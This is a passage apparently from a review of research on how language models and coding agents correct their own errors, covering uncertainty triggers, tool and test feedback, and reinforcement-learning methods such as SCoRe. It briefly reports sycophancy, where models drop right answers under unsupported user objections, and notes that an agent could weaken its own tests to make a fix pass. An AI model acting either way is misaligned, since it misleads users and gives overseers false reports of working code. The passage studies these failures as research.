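Token probabilities vary more, but a fixed threshold on them may not suit every model. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) reports that the correlation between entropy and the benefit of extra computation can change sign from one model family to another, so high entropy may mark a good time to intervene in one model and a bad time in another. On FEVER, a fact-checking test, one method with a fixed trigger used 16 times as much computation as Qwen3 4B working alone, but scored 32.2% compared with the model's 37.0%.

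### Resampling uncertain steps in coding agents

*Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents*, a paper by Almeida, Dasari and colleagues at an ICLR 2026 workshop, reports the most favorable result for frontier models. Their method estimates uncertainty at each step of a software task and combines the estimates along the trajectory. When uncertainty is high, the agent samples the step again. In tests with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 on SWE-Rebench, a set of tasks from real software projects, success on the first try rose by up to 15.6 points, and the agents took 1.2 to 3.0 times as long.

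Differences in setting could explain why Rakasi and colleagues found losses instead. The workshop agents were far more capable, resampled single steps instead of whole programs, and could see the results of running code as they worked. The 15.6-point gain is the largest among the models, not the average. The average uncertainty of the trajectories also fell by 6% to 20%, but this is weak evidence of better work, because resampling uncertain steps tends to lower uncertainty whether or not the new steps are right.

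A gain of this kind could come from correcting at the right steps or from making more attempts. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of failure prediction for coding agents, recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing actions at equal numbers of attempts. For the workshop method, a suitable baseline would resample the same number of steps, chosen at random. If this baseline gained nearly as much, the uncertainty signal would account for little of the improvement.

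### Following doubt without checking it

A trigger can also be a message that the model should be unsure, leaving the model to decide what to do. *Nudgeability* (Saxena and Upadhyay, 2026) tested how models respond to such a message. Just before a reasoning model finished thinking about a question, the researchers added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The model could continue thinking and then either answer or call a tool for help. Everything before the added sentence was identical, so any systematic difference must come from that sentence.

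Nine open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and GLM families answered questions from two multi-step reasoning tests. In every case, doubt made them call the tool more often than confidence did, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. The difference was between 53 and 70 points for two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3.

Ideally, a model would follow the sentence of doubt only on questions that it gets wrong without a tool. For each decision that the added sentence changed, Saxena and Upadhyay used the model's answer to the same question without a tool to check whether the new decision suited its ability. The median share of suitable changes was 42%, only 2 percentage points higher than if the same number of changes had been made on random questions.

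The 42% is less bad than it sounds, because most of the changes were from answering to calling the tool, and the models could answer most of the questions alone. Even random changes would usually be unnecessary. The small advantage over chance is more important. The models had some self-knowledge, since without any added sentence they called the tool more often on questions they would get wrong, by a median of 5.6 points. But they made little use of this when deciding whether to accept the inserted doubt.

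Theron's confidence tags had a similar effect on the repair of mathematical solutions, so the pattern is not specific to tools. But Saxena and Upadhyay never ran the tools, so their study measures decisions to seek help, not whether the help improved the answers.

### Recording confidence before criticism arrives

An agent's doubt is also easy to distort. In the FlipFlop experiment, unsupported challenges from a user led models to abandon right answers. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tries to prevent this by having an agent list its main claims, the evidence for each, and its confidence in each before it reads the user's reply. The agent then rechecks a claim if the user gives a specific reason to. If the objection is vague, it keeps the claims it was confident about and asks for details. The study, published in October 2026, covers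 five Gemini models, including Gemini 4.0 Argon.

The record helped much more when the models wrote it before reading a complaint. In one experiment, the models had finished reports or calculations, three quarters of which were right, and then received a valid correction if the draft was wrong or a mistaken objection if it was right. After the complaint, 58% of the drafts were right with no record, 65% when the models wrote the record after reading the complaint, and 89% when they wrote it beforehand. Models that wrote it beforehand still fixed 23 of the 25 wrong drafts, compared with 24 without a record, so the method didn't work just by making them reject complaints.

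A version for coding sessions uses the agent's confidence as the trigger. Before each reply, the agent states how confident it is that its current work is complete and checked, and it writes the full record only if that confidence is below 0.9. Gemini 3.8 Flash received a mix of valid bug reports and mistaken complaints, and the share of valid reports that led to a successful fix rose from 52% to 74%. This version also used 85% fewer tokens on records than one that wrote them at every turn, which could commit the agent too early to unfinished code. But the fixes relied on external feedback, because the user's report told the agent what might be wrong.

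#### Rechecking the weakest claim

Another version involves no user and comes closer to intrinsic self-correction. The agent writes a draft, lists the claims the draft depends on, and rechecks those it is least confident about. It changes the draft only if it finds a definite contradiction or calculation error. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, this raised accuracy by 1.0 to 5.0 points.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary answer | Accuracy, after rechecking | Confidence error, ordinary answer | Confidence error, after rechecking |
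|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 9.4% | 14.4% | 0.704 | 0.472 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.8% | 35.0% | 0.580 | 0.488 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.0% | 37.6% | 0.549 | 0.440 |
| Gemini 4.0 Argon | 45.6% | 46.6% | 0.438 | 0.344 |

(Confidence error is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where right counts as 1 and wrong as 0.)

All four models became better at judging their answers, but Argon, the most accurate, gained only one point of accuracy. Rechecking therefore helped Argon report its doubts more than it helped resolve them. The method also used 5% to 151% more tokens on short tasks, so some of the accuracy gain may come from the extra computation.

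Rechecking appeared to help more with programming. On DeepSWE, a set of software tasks, Argon's success rate rose from 58.4% to 66.4% with one agent program and from 73.2% to 79.5% with another. But the full procedure also included instructions to save work at intervals and review changes before submitting. In a comparison on 30 tasks, those two instructions accounted for five of the six additional tasks that the agent solved with the full procedure. On short command-line tasks, the extra checks sometimes made results worse.

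A confidence record can preserve mistakes as well as right answers. In a two-turn test of financial analysis, the smaller Gemini models often began with a wrong calculation and then received a helpful hint, so keeping their early guesses lowered their accuracy. The record was more reliable when it concerned a specific requirement that the agent had tested. The models judged whole patches poorly, since one missed case is enough to make a patch fail, but their confidence was much more accurate for the single requirement that a reviewer had challenged.

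## Experiments with tools, tests and retrieved evidence

A tool can reveal errors that a model would miss on rereading its own work, because the tool's output doesn't depend on the model's judgment of that work. For example, a program can crash, a test can fail, or a retrieved document can show that a date is wrong. However, the model usually chooses what to run or look up and has to interpret the result, so the weaknesses that caused the original error can also affect either step.

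In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the signals that systems use to improve themselves, from formal verifiers, such as the proof checkers behind recent results in mathematics, down to a model's assessment of its own work. They observe that systems have demonstrated more improvement with higher-ranked signals. But a strong signal can raise scores without any self-correction. The signal may be oracle feedback, or it may help just as much when the model discards its work and starts over instead of revising it.

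### The first experiments, in 2023

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had an agent write a note on what went wrong after each failed attempt, keep its latest notes, and start the task again. On ALFWorld, the simulated household, an agent using GPT-3 completed 130 of 134 chores over 12 trials. An agent that restarted without notes stopped improving after about six trials and ended about 22 percentage points lower. The environment signaled when a chore was complete, but no answer key identified the failures. A simple rule ended an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions.

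In one of the published Reflexion trajectories, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1, picked up the mug, walked to desk 2, and tried unsuccessfully to use the lamp from there. The agent wrote in its note that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, but its actual mistake was walking away from the lamp. It also noted that the lamp was on desk 1, and on the next trial it went straight there and succeeded. Some of Reflexion's gain may therefore come from remembering the layout of a room, which an agent that starts afresh has to rediscover.

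The method worked less well where such memories were little help. On WebShop, the simulated store, the researchers stopped after four trials because the agent wasn't improving. The method's gains on HotpotQA relied on the answer key.

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) compared self-correction with and without a search tool. GPT-3.5 answered a question, searched Google for evidence about its answer, used that evidence to criticize the answer, and revised it up to three times. In the version without the tool, the model followed the same prompts but wrote the evidence itself. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on 500 questions from each of three tests.

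| Method | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step first answer | 51.8 | 72.9 | 32.7 |
| Majority vote of ten answers | 52.6 | 75.4 | 35.8 |
| Search while answering, no revision | 52.0 | 63.7 | 39.1 |
| CRITIC without search | 55.2 | 73.5 | 33.1 |
| CRITIC with search | 62.0 | 75.1 | 40.3 |
| CRITIC with search, revising only wrong answers | 69.6 | 80.9 | 44.3 |

Search accounted for most of the improvement on all three tests. But on TriviaQA, a majority vote without search did as well. On HotpotQA, a model that searched while writing its first answer came within 1.2 points of CRITIC, or six questions. Much of the gain there seems to come from having a search engine rather than from correction, a confusion Kamoi and colleagues warned about. AmbigNQ is better evidence for correction, because searching after answering beat searching while answering by 10 points. Even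 that result may overstate CRITIC's advantage, since the method that searched while answering was weak and did worse on TriviaQA than a model with no search.

The last row is an oracle setting, which also allows an estimate of how often CRITIC did harm. The ordinary and oracle versions both chose the most probable next word every time and reused stored search results, so they should have treated the wrong answers identically. If so, the 7.6-point difference on AmbigNQ is the share of questions on which ordinary CRITIC changed a right answer to a wrong one. That implies a recovery rate of about 37% and a harm rate of about 15%, which is high for a method that consults outside evidence.

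Gou and colleagues also compared the oracle version of CRITIC with rejection sampling, which apparently used the answer key to choose among fresh answers. CRITIC scored 8.7 points higher on AmbigNQ and 2.3 points higher on HotpotQA, but 1.1 points lower on TriviaQA.

The tool mattered much less in mathematics, where GPT-3.5 solved problems by writing programs. On TabMWP, whose problems involve reading tables, CRITIC raised accuracy from 75% to 89% with an interpreter and to 87% without one. On GSM8K, accuracy rose 5.7 points with the interpreter and 4.5 without it. The worked examples in the critique prompt may have given the model information about the task that the first prompt lacked. An older model, text-davinci-003, needed the interpreter to improve on GSM8K, gaining 2.1 points with it and losing 1.8 without it.

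A tool can help even if it doesn't show whether an answer is correct. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, had models run their code, explain it in words, and compare the explanation with the request. In one example, a user wants the names of customers who have both an "On Road" order and a "Shipped" order. The model's first database query accepts either status. Its second requires a single order to have both, which is impossible, so the query returns an empty table. Without being told what the table should contain, the model notices the problem and writes a third query that finds the customers with each status separately and keeps the names on both lists.

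Self-debugging raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points on Spider, a set of database-query problems without unit tests, which run code on a given input and check the output. Accuracy rose by up to 12 points on tasks with unit tests. On TransCoder, a C++-to-Python translation task, the prompt included all ten of the tests that defined success, so the model had oracle feedback on whether its program was correct. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, the model saw one test and the researchers kept two hidden. Self-debugging matched or beat models that sampled more than ten times as many programs, though this comparison leaves out the computation used to write explanations.

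### Repair compared with fresh attempts

A loop that stops as soon as a program passes the grading tests has a harm rate of zero, so extra attempts cannot lower the score. A fair test of repair therefore compares it with generating the same number of programs from scratch and checking them with the same tests.

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repairing failed programs with writing the same total number of programs from scratch. GPT-4 wrote several programs for each of 300 problems from APPS, a collection of programming challenges. If all of them failed, it explained each failure and wrote one or more repairs. Ten initial programs with one repair each (20 in total, counting originals and repairs) were 1.05 times as successful as 20 fresh programs. Two initial programs with ten repairs each (22 in total) were only 0.97 times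 as successful as 22 fresh ones.

Starting from a varied set of programs helped more than repeatedly repairing the same one, probably because a varied set was more likely to include a program that was nearly right. GPT-4's largest relative gain from repair was 8%, while GPT-3.5 gained slightly on APPS, and only with many initial programs. The tests were an oracle, but both methods could use them, so the comparison is fair. The trends also held when the researchers counted tokens instead of programs.

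Newer models do somewhat better. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) gave seven models from 2024 and 2025 up to five attempts at each of the 164 short Python problems in HumanEval, showing them the error message after each failure. All seven improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 points. The largest gain, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, is partly an artifact, because the model's reasoning sometimes prevented the grading program from finding the model's code. For four models, Arimbur also drew five fresh samples.

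| Model | First attempt | Up to four repairs | Five fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6% | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Repair solved fewer problems than fresh sampling with the smallest model and more with two larger ones, but the differences were only four to six problems. The repairs were also generated by always choosing the most probable next token, while the fresh samples were generated randomly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the error message.

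Arimbur concludes that repair always uses fewer tokens than resampling. With Llama 3.3 70B, repair used 112,000 tokens and resampling used 231,000. But repair stopped at the first success, whereas resampling drew all five samples for every problem, even when the first one succeeded. If resampling had also stopped at the first success, it would have needed roughly 250 samples instead of 820, or about 70,000 tokens, which is fewer than repair used. This estimate assumes that first samples succeed about as often as the model's first attempts did.

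#### Separating the test result from the failed program

A repair prompt shows the model both its failed program and evidence of the failure. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) argues that feedback should be valuable because of the evidence, so experiments need to separate its effect from that of seeing the failed code again. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, did so with a placebo, a notice saying only that the program was wrong. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder tried the 378 problems of MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests, and had up to eight retries on those they failed.

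| What the retry prompt adds to the task | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and placebo notice | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with a written diagnosis first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Seeing the failed program lowered the two smaller models' scores by 6 to 7 points. The test output, which gave the failing input, the expected value and the actual value, had no statistically detectable benefit over the placebo. This is surprising, since the output came from the tests that Verma used for grading and should have given that condition an advantage. Verma notes that other placebo-controlled work on models below 1.5 billion parameters found a benefit from the content of feedback.

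The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 12.2 points higher with test feedback than with no retries, but the gain came from having more attempts rather than from the feedback. The same was true of the small code models that rewrote their programs until the benchmark's tests passed.

Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. After seeing its failed program, a model wrote an almost identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when it started from scratch. Asking the model for a written diagnosis weakened the effect but used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many tokens as fresh attempts.

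Across six runs, including two with DeepSeek-Coder models, the penalty for seeing the failed program was smaller in models that started out more accurate (a correlation of 0.96). Verma suggests that a better model's failed program is a better place to start. But part of this correlation is automatic, because a more accurate model has fewer failures on which to lose points. The penalty divided by the share of problems that needed a retry is between 14% and 18% in all four runs with models of up to 3 billion parameters, 11% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model and 7% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Larger models seem less affected by anchoring, but the evidence comes mainly from the runs with the two largest models.

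### The competence of whoever gives the feedback

Olausson and colleagues also kept the repairing model the same and changed which model explained the failure. When GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote the explanations for Code Llama, or GPT-4 wrote them for GPT-3.5, repair beat both self-repair and fresh samples from the weaker model at every budget. The experiment doesn't compare the mixed system with fresh samples from the stronger model, although a developer with access to GPT-4 could ask it to write the program instead.

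In a smaller experiment, 16 people explained what was wrong with 40 programs that GPT-4 had written. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs for each explanation. The repairs passed 33.3% of the time when GPT-4 used its own explanations and 52.6% of the time when it used the human ones. On the hardest problems, the human explanations raised the rate from 3.7% to 14.7%.

The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. GPT-4 could write many repairs once someone else had diagnosed the error. But people sometimes supplied more than a diagnosis. An explanation might recommend a different algorithm that GPT-4 might not have thought of. The experiment therefore shows that better feedback helps, but not that GPT-4 lacked only a way to spot its mistakes.

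Feedback from a weaker source can make a model's answers much worse. Reitich had Llama 3.2 and Mistral solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after reading each other's worked solutions.

| | Llama 3.2, reading Mistral | Mistral, reading Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 83.8% | 34.6% |
| Accuracy with the other's solution | 67.4% | 85.2% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 32 of 81 | 263 of 327 |
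| Right answers spoiled | 114 of 419 | 10 of 173 |

Mistral's solutions helped Llama correct 40% of its errors, but they also led it to change 27% of its right answers to wrong ones. Llama had started with more than five right answers for every wrong one, so at that rate it would have lost accuracy even if it had corrected every error. Mistral's gain of more than 50 points is weaker evidence of correction than it seems. Mistral would have scored about 83.8% by just copying Llama's answers, so its own work added at most a point or two.

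The same risk exists in programming. In Reitich's experiment, revision broke 100 working MBPP programs when it drew on material from a second model, compared with 28 without that material. An agent that asks another model for help therefore needs a way to tell whether that model is more reliable than the agent itself on the problem at hand.

### Tests that the agent writes itself

In programming work, there is often no existing test for a bug, so many agents write their own. Running these tests shows what the code actually outputs, but the agent still determines what the output should be. If it fails to handle an empty list when it writes a function, it may also leave that case out of the tests.

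In Reflexion's programming experiments, GPT-4 wrote up to six tests for each problem and revised its program if any failed. Its score on HumanEval rose from 80% to 91%, but its score on MBPP fell from 80% to 77%. Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to the tests. The agent submitted any program that passed all its own tests, and these programs were wrong 1.4% of the time on HumanEval and 16.3% of the time on MBPP.

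Failed tests were also an unreliable sign of faulty code. When a program failed at least one of the agent's own tests, it was still correct in 40% of cases on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP. The agent could sometimes recognize that the test was wrong and keep its code.

The agent improved on a single attempt only when it used both tests and written reflection. On 50 hard problems in the Rust programming language, GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt and 68% with the full method. Without tests it solved 52%, because it kept editing programs without knowing when to stop. With tests but no written reflection, it solved 60%. The 68% and 52% scores each differ from the single-attempt score by only four problems. The study didn't try generating several independent programs and using the self-written tests to choose among them, so it's unclear how much of the 11-point gain on HumanEval came from revision.

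*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem with much stronger models and real software. One agent reads the bug report and writes a test without seeing any attempted fix. A program checks that the test fails on the original code, then locks the test. A second agent writes a fix and may revise it up to five times using the test's output. Because the test is locked, the second agent can't weaken it to suit the fix, but the two agents may still misunderstand the bug in the same way.

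The system found that a fix for Django, a web framework, mishandled empty lists. The fix was supposed to reject arguments of the wrong type, but it checked the type only if the argument counted as true in Python, and an empty list doesn't. The test used an empty list as the argument and failed. The agent changed the condition to check for a missing value instead, and the fix passed.

On SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real software bugs, results depended on who wrote the tests. Both agents used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B except where the table lists another model.

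| Repair agent | Source of the tests | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 61.2% |
| Original | Original Qwen model | 57.3% |
| Original | GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% |
| Trained | None | 68.3% |
| Trained | Trained Qwen model | 72.6% |

Qwen got worse at repairing code when it used tests it had written itself. Only 22.2% of its attempts produced a test that failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference fix. A test that rejects the reference fix will probably also reject other good fixes, and the agent then has to decide whether to trust its fix or the test. Training raised the figure to 62.2%, and the trained repair agent then scored 4.3 points higher with the tests than without them. Most of the total gain of 11.4 points came from better first fixes.

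The trained pair received no feedback from the benchmark's hidden tests or from a stronger model while it worked, so its gain doesn't depend on oracle feedback at the time of use. The hidden tests graded only its final fixes. However, Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the full system used more computation than the baseline. Nobody has yet compared the 4.3-point gain with the gain from using the same computation to generate fresh fixes and choosing among them with the locked test.

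### What an error message tells the agent

Some error messages almost specify the repair. In Arimbur's experiments on HumanEval, models eventually fixed about 77% of undefined-name errors and about 66% of Python syntax errors, but only about 45% of errors in which the program ran and gave the wrong output. A message about an undefined name identifies what to look for, while a failed test shows only that something in the logic is wrong. Larger gains from execution feedback on easy benchmarks may therefore be weak evidence about whether agents can correct faults in their plans.

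An agent's failed tool calls produce error messages too, but small models often ignore them. In *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026), Gumaan measured this in six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Once the transcript contained a failed call, the probability that the model would make the same call again rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The model can copy the recorded call instead of avoiding it, which looks like the anchoring that Verma found in code.

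Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Failure makes the agent stronger*, tried to train this habit away. They took successful sequences of tool calls and broke one call in each, for example by choosing the wrong tool or corrupting an argument. A language model simulated the resulting error message. They then used reinforcement learning to train their models to write a short diagnosis of the error, followed by the correct call from the original sequence.

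After training, Llama 3.1 8B's score on the multi-turn part of BFCL v3, a public test of tool use, rose from 5.1% to 7.1%, Qwen2.5 7B's from 11.0% to 14.9%, and Qwen3 4B's from 16.3% to 20.8%. The models weren't given the correct calls during this test, so the gains didn't come from an oracle. But the comparison is only with each model before training, and practice on correct tool calls might have helped by itself. Even after training, the models failed at least 79% of the tasks. Planted errors are also usually easier to fix than a model's own errors.

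#### Why later attempts add less

In *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics*, Dixit (2026) studied an agent that edits and analyzes photographs. A Gemini model turns an instruction such as "blur the smallest object" into a plan, and image-processing tools carry it out. A second copy of Gemini compares the result with the instruction and explains any failure. The first copy then revises the plan. Across ten kinds of task with 200 images each, cumulative success rose from 62% on the first attempt to 70% on the second and 75% on the third, then leveled off at about 79% by the fifth.

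The first retry fixed 8 of every 38 failures, or 21%, and the next fixed 5 of the remaining 30, or 17%. The last two retries together fixed only 4 of the remaining 25. Dixit noticed that later plans often reworded earlier ones without changing their structure. The tools also limited success, since the object detector had missed the object in about 22% of failures. But the success rate would also level off if the agent solved the easier tasks first, as happens with fresh attempts. Without a comparison run using fresh plans, the results can't show a limit specific to self-correction.

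The feedback in this study came from a model rather than an oracle, and that model may miss the same errors as the planner. The verifier's decisions ended the loop and apparently also determined what counted as success, so a lenient verifier would raise the curve. Dixit reports that later attempts corrected 25% to 33% of failures, but the curve implies 17 of every 38, or about 45%.

When agents use tests, the early attempts also produce a disproportionate share of the gain. In Arimbur's study, two rounds of repair achieved 76% to 95% of the gain from four. Verma found that about half of the gain from eight retries came in the first two, even when the model started afresh each time.

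### Evidence that doesn't reach the answer

A search agent may fail to correct an error because its search doesn't return the right document or because it doesn't open that document. It may also read the relevant passage and still repeat its earlier answer, or keep searching until its budget runs out. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) tested these possibilities by varying the evidence a model received. The experiments used BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Each model first answered without any evidence, and the researchers then put its wrong answer back into the conversation as its own earlier reply.

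Better search results alone helped little. When each search returned 20 results instead of five, two recent open models, Qwen3.5 35B and Nemotron 3 Nano 30B, increased the share of answer-containing documents they found by 8.6 percentage points. Their accuracy changed by only 0.5 points (95% confidence interval −5 to 6). In a smaller experiment with about 25 questions per model, the researchers put a page containing the answer at the top of the first list of results. The agents still opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of attempts.

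Putting the decisive passage into the model's input had a much larger effect. Compared with an irrelevant passage, it raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. These gains show how much accuracy the agents were losing by failing to find or read the evidence. A deployed agent couldn't obtain them this way, because the researchers used the benchmark's answers to select the passages, which makes this too a form of oracle feedback.

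Nemotron gained less partly because it often didn't finish. In 19 of 51 attempts, it had the decisive passage from the start but searched until it reached its limit of 20 rounds, then returned nothing even when asked for a final answer. When it gave an answer that the grading program could read, it was right in 21 of 26 cases. A developer who looked only at accuracy might try to improve its reasoning when it mainly needed a better rule for when to stop.

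Pagadala and colleagues tested whether a model would give up a wrong answer once it had the evidence. They turned off search and gave four models passages containing the right answer. The passages were identical with and without the model's earlier answer in the conversation. The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the earlier answer was present.

| Model | Model had stated it confidently | User insisted on it |
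|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | −16.1 | −32.9 |

Three of the four models almost always gave up their own confident mistakes. Nemotron often repeated its mistake, although it got 73% of the questions right from the same passages when its earlier answer was left out. Of the 67 right answers gpt-oss lost when a user insisted on the wrong answer, 34 became refusals and only 19 became the user's answer. In some of those refusals, the model may have been declining to confirm a claim that the passages didn't support.

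The condition without an earlier answer amounts to a fresh attempt with the same evidence. Clearing the conversation before answering would therefore have raised Nemotron's score by about 16 points but made little difference for the other three models.

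## Experiments that train models to correct themselves

Unlike prompts and tools, training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes. Training could therefore raise the recovery rate, lower the harm rate, or let the model find answers it couldn't find before. In experiments since 2024, it has greatly lowered the harm rate and raised the recovery rate by less. Researchers still disagree about whether it lets models find new answers.

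### Why imitating corrections disappoints

The obvious method is to collect transcripts in which a model corrects a mistake and train the model to reproduce them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 MATH problems in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In the revision prompt, they told the model that the solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any error.

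"Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning" used two kinds of training transcripts: revisions in which the model had fixed its own wrong answer, and artificial pairs that joined a wrong answer to a right one. Further runs added transcripts in which both answers were right. The last row of the table shows SCoRe, the method developed after these attempts. The paper reports changed answers as shares of all problems, from which the recovery and harm rates can be calculated by division.

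| Training | First answer right | Right after revision | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| Successful revisions, plus right answers kept right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Artificial pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Artificial pairs, plus right answers kept right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
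| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Training only on successful revisions made the model change even more correct answers to incorrect ones, probably because the first answer was wrong in every example. Adding examples of correct answers that stayed correct fixed this, but the model then changed very little. When it was trained on the artificial pairs with these examples added, it didn't correct any wrong answers or make any correct ones wrong.

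The training errors also differed from the errors the model made later. As training on the artificial pairs continued, the model got better at fixing a stored set of the original model's first answers and worse at fixing its own. The same thing happened in programming with Gemini 1.0 Pro. Training on pairs raised its success at repairing faulty programs written by PaLM 2 from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when the trained model revised its own HumanEval programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

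### Rewarding the improvement between attempts

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it has just written. A program scores each answer against a key, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. This solves the problem of unfamiliar errors, but the model can still learn to make no real change. When Kumar and colleagues trained the model this way to give a correct second answer, both answers improved, but the gap between them did not widen. The model gets full reward whether it corrects a mistake or gets the answer right the first time and leaves it unchanged.

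SCoRe has two stages to prevent this. The opening stage rewards only the second answer and penalizes the model if its first answers drift from those of the original model. Many first answers therefore stay wrong, and the model can earn a reward on those problems only by changing them. The next stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus:

bonus = α × (score of second answer − score of first answer)

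Each score is 1 or 0, so the bonus is α when the model corrects a wrong answer, −α when it changes a right answer to a wrong one, and zero otherwise. Kumar and colleagues recommend setting α above 1. Taken literally, this makes the total reward higher for a wrong answer followed by a right one (1 + α) than for two right answers (2), which could encourage worse first answers. This doesn't seem to have happened on MATH, since 60.0% of first answers were correct with or without the bonus.

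After SCoRe training, the model's revisions corrected its answers to 29 of the 500 problems and made 7 right answers wrong. Revision had lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training, and afterwards it raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. The trained model still left more than 85% of its errors uncorrected.

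One of the repairs also suggests that the model can solve a problem again without finding its mistake. The task was to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. The model first multiplied 4 × 6 × 8 to get 192 and gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt it replaced the 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7, which gave 24 and the right answer, 3. The second attempt did not identify the error in the first calculation.

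A fair baseline is a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning that answers once. It scored 61.8%. SCoRe scored 2.6 points higher, a difference of 13 problems, but gave twice as many answers. SCoRe compared better when both methods gave the same number of answers. With 32 answers per problem, a majority vote over independent attempts gained 7.4 points, while a vote in which half of the answers were revisions gained 10.5.

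The gain was larger in programming. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval, where revision raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%, with a recovery rate of 32% and a harm rate of 6%. They trained both Gemini models for only one round of revision, and both have long been superseded.

*ReCrit* (2026) tests a related reward on a newer small model, Qwen3.5-4B, which revises its answer after receiving criticism. Training with this reward, which takes into account how the answer changes, raised the model's average accuracy after revision from 38.2% to 51.5% on three benchmarks. A standard form of reinforcement learning raised it to 40.5%. Because a critic supplies the feedback, the result mainly reflects how well the model tells good criticism from bad.

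### How models learn to backtrack without a prompt

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 acquired their habit of writing "wait" and trying another approach largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and the weight of each solution in training is

weight = (its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

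If two of eight solutions are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution gets a weight of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the right solutions more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

This reward does not directly target checking or backtracking. But if solutions that include these steps are right more often, training will make the steps more common. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar explanation for why the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version of the model, grew longer during training.

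Pretrained models occasionally backtrack even before reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a solution by the pretrained Qwen2.5 7B to a competition problem about 900 residents and four kinds of possession. The model calculates that −88/3 people own all four, writes that the number can't be negative, and starts again. Its second attempt ends in the contradiction 900 = 1924, and its third reaches the right answer, 73. Such solutions were rare, and Yue and colleagues selected this one by hand from 2,048 attempts. Reinforcement learning seems to have made this existing behavior common.

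### How often reflection changes an answer

Reasoning models reflect on their answers in almost every long solution. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether this habit explains the models' success, using eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b. They collected 3,427 solutions per model on five sets of mathematics problems and had another model mark every line that stated a possible final answer. Human checkers agreed with 94% of a sample of its marks. The researchers counted everything after the first such answer as reflection.

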